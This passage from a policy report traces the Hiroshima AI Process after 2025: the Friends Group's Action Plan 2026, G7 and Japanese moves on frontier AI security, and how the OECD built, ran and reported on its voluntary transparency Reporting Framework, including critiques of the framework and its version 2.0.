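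A second meeting followed at the same hotel on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. By then the Friends Group had 66 members and the Partners' Community had 38. MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) reports 190 participants, including representatives of 34 Friends Group members and 32 partner organisations. Ministers or their equivalents came from nine countries, including Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Peru.

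Kishida launched the group without any African government, but Kenya and Nigeria had joined by October 2025. Only about half the members sent anyone to the 2026 meeting, compared with the roughly 40 countries and regions represented a year earlier. Many governments seem more willing to join the process than to spend time on it.

The main result was the Action Plan 2026, a list of things that members and partners would do voluntarily over the following year. MIC's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* names the organisations responsible for each:

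| Action | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the Reporting Framework | OECD, MIC, Thailand's foreign ministry |
| Seminars and online information on AI governance and transparency | MIC, Egyptian and Singaporean authorities, and companies and organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SaferAI |
| Studies of how well the Reporting Framework fits national frameworks | MIC, Singapore's media and technology regulator, Fayston Preparatory School |
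| Sharing examples of AI used for social problems | MIC, GPAI, the UN Development Programme and several companies |
| AI courses and training, with a focus on poorer countries | World Bank, MIC, Japan's aid agency, Microsoft and others |

The plan is more concrete than a declaration because outsiders can check whether the named organisations held their workshops and courses. But it is mostly education, and none of the actions involves checking a developer's conduct. The studies in the third row are the most relevant to interoperability, which Japan had pressed for since Takasaki, but only two public authorities and a South Korean preparatory school had signed up for them.

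### Iida's colleagues and successors

Iida, by then an adviser, was still chairing the Friends Group in November 2025. Takuo Imagawa, MIC's vice-minister for policy coordination, is the most senior civil servant now visibly involved. He took part in the 2025 Tokyo meeting, accompanied Prime Minister Ishiba to the G7 summit in Canada that June, and presented for the ministry at the 2026 meeting.

Yukio Teramura, who worked with Iida on the 2025 slide deck about the process, is less prominent, and MIC's account of the 2026 meeting does not list him among the speakers. The ministry's Office of AI Policy in Tokyo, which MIC gives as the contact for the meeting, handles the day-to-day work, but no successor has yet taken on Iida's combination of posts.

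### Takaichi, the G7 ministers and frontier AI

The political setting has changed since Iida's negotiations. On 20 October 2026 the G7's digital ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the French chair's statement covered cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of human control. The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release.

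The statement called for a "convergent" approach to understanding risks and incidents and sharing information about them. This approach applies to information and does not commit the EU and Japan to similar laws, although "convergent" sounds stronger than the "interoperability" of 2023. The statement also mentioned the option of a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate work on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but the ministers did not decide to create one.

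The statement still treated the Hiroshima AI Process as a basis for further cooperation and listed the Reporting Framework among the existing work that governments could use. Hisayuki Fujii, the MIC minister, told the meeting that the process was a common foundation for international AI governance and had to respond quickly to new risks. He offered to cooperate on risk assessment and information-sharing, and wanted to use the Friends Group, which had 70 members by August, to spread the G7's values.

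春夏冬 argued that Japan benefits when the G7 builds on existing schemes, because it can propose its own instead of competing to design a new body. That is a sound reading of Japan's interests, but it is less clear that the Reporting Framework suits the task. A government facing a fast-moving cyberattack needs confidential information quickly, while the framework collects voluntary, public reports.

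Prime Minister Takaichi has moved towards a more active role for the state in AI. On 10 July 2026 she ordered a review of Japan's AI law and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. She also promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute and told her AI minister, Kimi Onoda, to arrange for Japan to host an AI summit soon, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. On 28 October she announced a high-level AI dialogue with Germany, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*.

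On 9 November Takaichi took part online in a French-hosted meeting on AI security. According to Jiji Press in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she cited cyberattacks and loss of control as new challenges and said international cooperation was essential because their effects cross borders. Kishida had made the same argument about borders in 2023, but he usually named disinformation as the risk. Jiji's brief report mentions her plan for an AI summit but not the Hiroshima AI Process.

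Takaichi did not sign the meeting's closing document, according to an article on a small German-language news site about Japan (Ziegler 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*). If that is correct, her support for international cooperation did not extend to this document.

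## What did Cormann, Plonk and Perset do at the OECD?

The OECD supplied the G7 with analysis in 2023 and has run the Reporting Framework since 2025. Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general, publicly backed the process on the organisation's behalf. Audrey Plonk, who oversees its digital work, argued that countries should make their approaches to AI more similar. Karine Perset worked most directly on the framework. She explained it in public and co-wrote the first OECD study of the companies' reports.

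### The 2023 report and the revised OECD AI Principles

For the 2023 negotiations, OECD staff wrote a stocktaking report, *Towards a G7 Common Understanding of Generative AI*. They asked the G7 governments which opportunities and risks mattered most to them, and disinformation was among the main risks named. The report became part of the Comprehensive Policy Framework that December (OECD, 2024). A survey like this helps a chair find common ground, but it cannot establish how likely or serious each risk is. The governments' answers may partly explain why Kishida talked so much about disinformation.

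OECD members revised the OECD AI Principles in May 2024, at the Paris meeting where Kishida launched the Friends Group. The 2019 text covered all kinds of AI, with five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. Members kept that structure but added more on safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information. For example, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They also called for "interoperable" AI policies, using the compromise word from Takasaki in a text that applies well beyond the G7.

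### How the Code became a questionnaire

When the G7 published the Code, it had no way of finding out who followed it. G7 ministers promised to work on one in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, and their digital working group, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor voluntary adoption. The OECD drafted questions based on the Code's 11 actions, with help from companies, academics and civil society groups, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

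Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. The OECD presented the results to the G7 on 18 September. It then had to design an easier online form and compare the questions with existing reporting schemes, so that companies would not need to provide the same information twice. The OECD had hoped to finish in 2024 but opened the framework on 7 February 2025.

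The final version had 39 questions in seven areas:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- publishing information about advanced AI systems;
- governing the organisation and handling incidents;
- labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
- researching AI safety;
- advancing human and global interests.

Organisations could answer at any length and describe the whole company, a particular model or both. The OECD publishes the answers on a public website, but organisations do not need an outside audit to take part.

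Some of the companies that later reported had helped develop the questions. The OECD (2025) called large developers "instrumental" in the pilot. Their involvement probably made the questions easier to answer, but it also gave them a say in how much they would have to disclose. Even so, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework had submitted a report. Their study, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is the most detailed outside assessment of the first round.

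### Cormann's part

In Paris, Cormann had promised Kishida the OECD's continued help. At the launch nine months later, he said the OECD was committed to "promoting transparency, comparable reporting and co-operation among global stakeholders". He expected companies to contribute to responsible AI by sharing their practices. The OECD named 13 companies that had already pledged to report, of which seven were Japanese, six American and none European.

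Other officials spoke for the OECD at the next two stages. When the OECD (2025) published its first findings in September 2025, it quoted Jerry Sheehan, the director for science, technology and innovation, who said that voluntary reporting could spread good practice and "reduce regulatory fragmentation". For version 2.0, the OECD (2026) quoted Yasushi Masaki, a deputy secretary-general. Cormann therefore mainly gave the scheme the authority of his office, which matters for a voluntary programme that has to attract large companies.

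His more recent statements on AI have been about economic growth. In February 2026 he told the India AI Impact Summit that adopting AI could raise labour productivity in OECD and G20 countries by up to one percentage point a year over the next decade. He also said that AI firms were receiving 61% of the world's venture capital, or $259 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). In September he warned Europe against missing the AI transformation, according to Euronews' *OECD chief* (2026).

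### Plonk on harmonisation and adoption

Plonk connected growth with trust in December 2024, when she spoke by video link at an Internet Governance Forum session that Iida moderated. She said the OECD was trying to "provide harmonization across different approaches", according to the IGF's captions, which contain many errors. One word of a spoken remark is weak evidence, though "harmonization" suggests more similar rules than "interoperability" does. She said the OECD would do this by giving governments the same evidence. The OECD.AI Policy Observatory had 60 participating jurisdictions, and the OECD's expert community had more than 400 people, some of them in a new group on AI, data and privacy.

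She also thought the debate's focus on the safety of frontier models left out everyday use of AI. The OECD's data showed that "at best" about 8% of firms had adopted it, and these were mostly large companies. Plonk said that to raise that number, AI had to be trustworthy, and governments had to put other conditions in place for safety, security and fairness.

The 8% figure is now two years old, and AI use has grown enormously since. Plonk attributed it to distrust, but cost, a shortage of skilled staff or the lack of an obvious use can also put a firm off, and she gave no evidence on which of these factors mattered most. Published reports can build trust only among people who know about them. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people, mainly from the AI community, and about half said they were familiar with the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents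 through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness among ordinary business customers is probably lower.

Plonk kept working on both subjects in 2026. In February she wrote a post with Perset and Sara Rendtorff-Smith, the new head of the AI division, about the OECD's activities at the India summit (listed in the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*). These included a session on the Reporting Framework with MIC, Microsoft and the Indian company Infosys. The participants discussed how voluntary reporting could complement national policies, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page. In March Plonk moderated at the Friends Group's Tokyo meeting and then joined an OECD discussion on how to get more firms and workers to adopt trustworthy AI (OECD, 2026).

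### Perset and the first reports

Perset oversees the Observatory and GPAI's network of experts. She recorded a video introduction to the framework for a University of Tokyo event in July 2025. In an interview for the podcast *The Road to Accountable AI*, she argued for common tools such as a global system for reporting AI incidents. According to the podcast's summary, she reasoned that many industries rely on the same algorithms and therefore share risks, so countries that do not coordinate may repeat one another's mistakes. This is a good argument for sharing information about failures but a weaker one for common rules, because countries can learn from the same incident and still choose different remedies.

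Perset's main published work on the process is *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a paper with Fialho Esposito published on 25 September 2025. They analysed reports from 20 organisations across the seven areas of the questionnaire and called the results "preliminary insights".

They found that large technology firms generally had the most advanced methods for evaluating risks, especially risks to society. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds at which they add safeguards. Many organisations combined several protections, such as filtering training data, moderating model output and releasing systems in stages. Companies with consumer products tended to publish documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts.

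Labelling was less advanced. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the paper, reports that most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few outside the larger firms had adopted watermarks or other technical ways to trace content. Kishida had promoted such tools in Kyoto and Paris.

Several participants also said that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is the most direct evidence that the framework changed anything inside a company, although it too is self-reported.

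The data cannot show whether the organisations did what they described or whether their safeguards worked. All 20 had volunteered, and they may well be more careful than developers that did not take part. Without an earlier round for comparison, the paper cannot show that the Code changed their behaviour. They might have taken the same steps because of customers, their own safety policies or European law. Frank Hersey of the news service MLex noted that the organisations often mentioned EU legislation as an influence (Hersey (2025), *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*).

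The OECD overstated this evidence in its publicity. It began its press release by stating that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, when the reports showed only that developers said so. In the summary on its website, it claimed that transparency was "becoming a norm", which reports from 20 volunteers cannot establish. The OECD designed the framework, runs it and analyses the results, so it has an interest in presenting the scheme as a success.

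### Why the counts differ

OECD pages and outside studies give several totals for the reports, mostly because they were counting at different times.

| Date | Reports | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | First batch published by the OECD |
| September 2025 | 20 | Reports analysed by Perset and Fialho Esposito |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | Reports reviewed by Bogen and colleagues |
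| End of 2025 | 25 | All reports published that year |
| June–September 2026 | 31 | Reports submitted under version 2.0 |

The OECD says on its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page that the 2025 paper analysed 25 reports. The paper's abstract gives 20, which must be right, since the total had reached only 24 two months after publication. Adding the 25 and the 31 may also count some organisations twice, because the OECD invites participants to update their reports every year.

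### Could anyone compare or check the reports?

Cormann had promised comparable reporting, but the first reports were hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused more on its models. A third of the organisations linked extensively to other documents, which a company can change after submitting its report.

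The wording of the questions made this worse, because many asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. Companies could answer a question on privacy by saying they had a privacy policy, and few explained how they kept personal details out of training data or a model's answers. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. They described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would help readers judge the results. Some leading model developers had the resources to answer in detail but relied on links to their own policies.

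Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and Joshua Meltzer, who co-wrote the study, had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared. The study criticizes large developers, which suggests that these connections did not soften the findings much. The recommendations are fairly mild, however. Bogen and colleagues wanted reports to state which parts an independent auditor had checked, but did not call for compulsory audits.

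Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 reporting firms, including Google, OpenAI and seven Japanese companies. Ema (2025) explained in *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは？* that the firms were unsure whether to write about a system or the whole company, and whether to answer as developers or providers. They also had different readers in mind, from regulators and business customers to job applicants and their own staff. They wanted clearer templates but worried that someone would use the reports to score or rank them.

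The two wishes conflict, because clearer templates make reports easier to rank. The OECD accepted that comparability was "sometimes limited" and passed on the participants' argument that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from reporting. The argument has some merit, because a ranking based on unchecked self-descriptions would reward good writing, and a company that admitted a weakness could fall below one that hid it. But a hospital choosing between two AI suppliers has to compare them. Independent checks would address the concern about honesty better than avoiding comparison would, though they would cost more and might deter small firms.

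Business groups were generally positive about a scheme that left these decisions to them. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) called it a "promising potential tool" and stressed that companies would report at their own discretion. Amanda Craig of Microsoft said it could streamline reporting. Paula Goldman of Salesforce later made the commercial argument more directly. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, she described differing national rules as a bigger obstacle to responsible AI adoption than purely technical problems. Multinational companies save money when countries ask for the same information, whether or not the requirements are demanding.

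### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD addressed several of these complaints in version 2.0, which it tested with organisations from seven countries. Model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use) can now focus on the questions relevant to their role. Version 2.0 also adds the simpler form for smaller firms and questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Inside AI risk management*, which the OECD published in November 2026, explains that several questions combine tick-boxes with written answers so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice and then read how each applies it.

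In the first results, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Only eight said they assessed the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, as well as the model. Both figures are based on what organisations say they do. The second is more worrying because an agent with access to a company's payment system can do damage that a test of the model alone would miss.

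Participation has grown, but not all the leading developers have committed. The list of pledges the OECD (2026) published in May includes Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. It does not include Anthropic or Google, which both reported in 2025, though either may have submitted a new report since. Meta is on neither the 2025 nor the 2026 list, even though its representative at Plonk's December 2024 session called the company an early adopter of the Code.

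The first version also limited reporting to organisations based in countries that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or had adopted the OECD AI Principles. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries whose governments supported the process through the Friends Group but whose organisations could not report under it. These included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Thailand, although the position of three EU members among the 13 was unclear.

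The French organisation CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies it. Its researchers reported in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the questions covered topics also in the EU rules, and that 58% of those aligned strongly or partly with the EU requirements. That is about 46% of all the questions. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it in a voluntary report, but the report does not release the company from any duty under EU law.

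Version 2.0 leaves a more basic problem unsolved. Organisations still do not have to state which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's 100 largest companies disclose about AI. In that study, 71 companies reported at least one safeguard, but they rarely linked it to a specific risk. Without that link, a customer or regulator cannot tell whether a company has dealt with its most serious risks or only the easiest ones.
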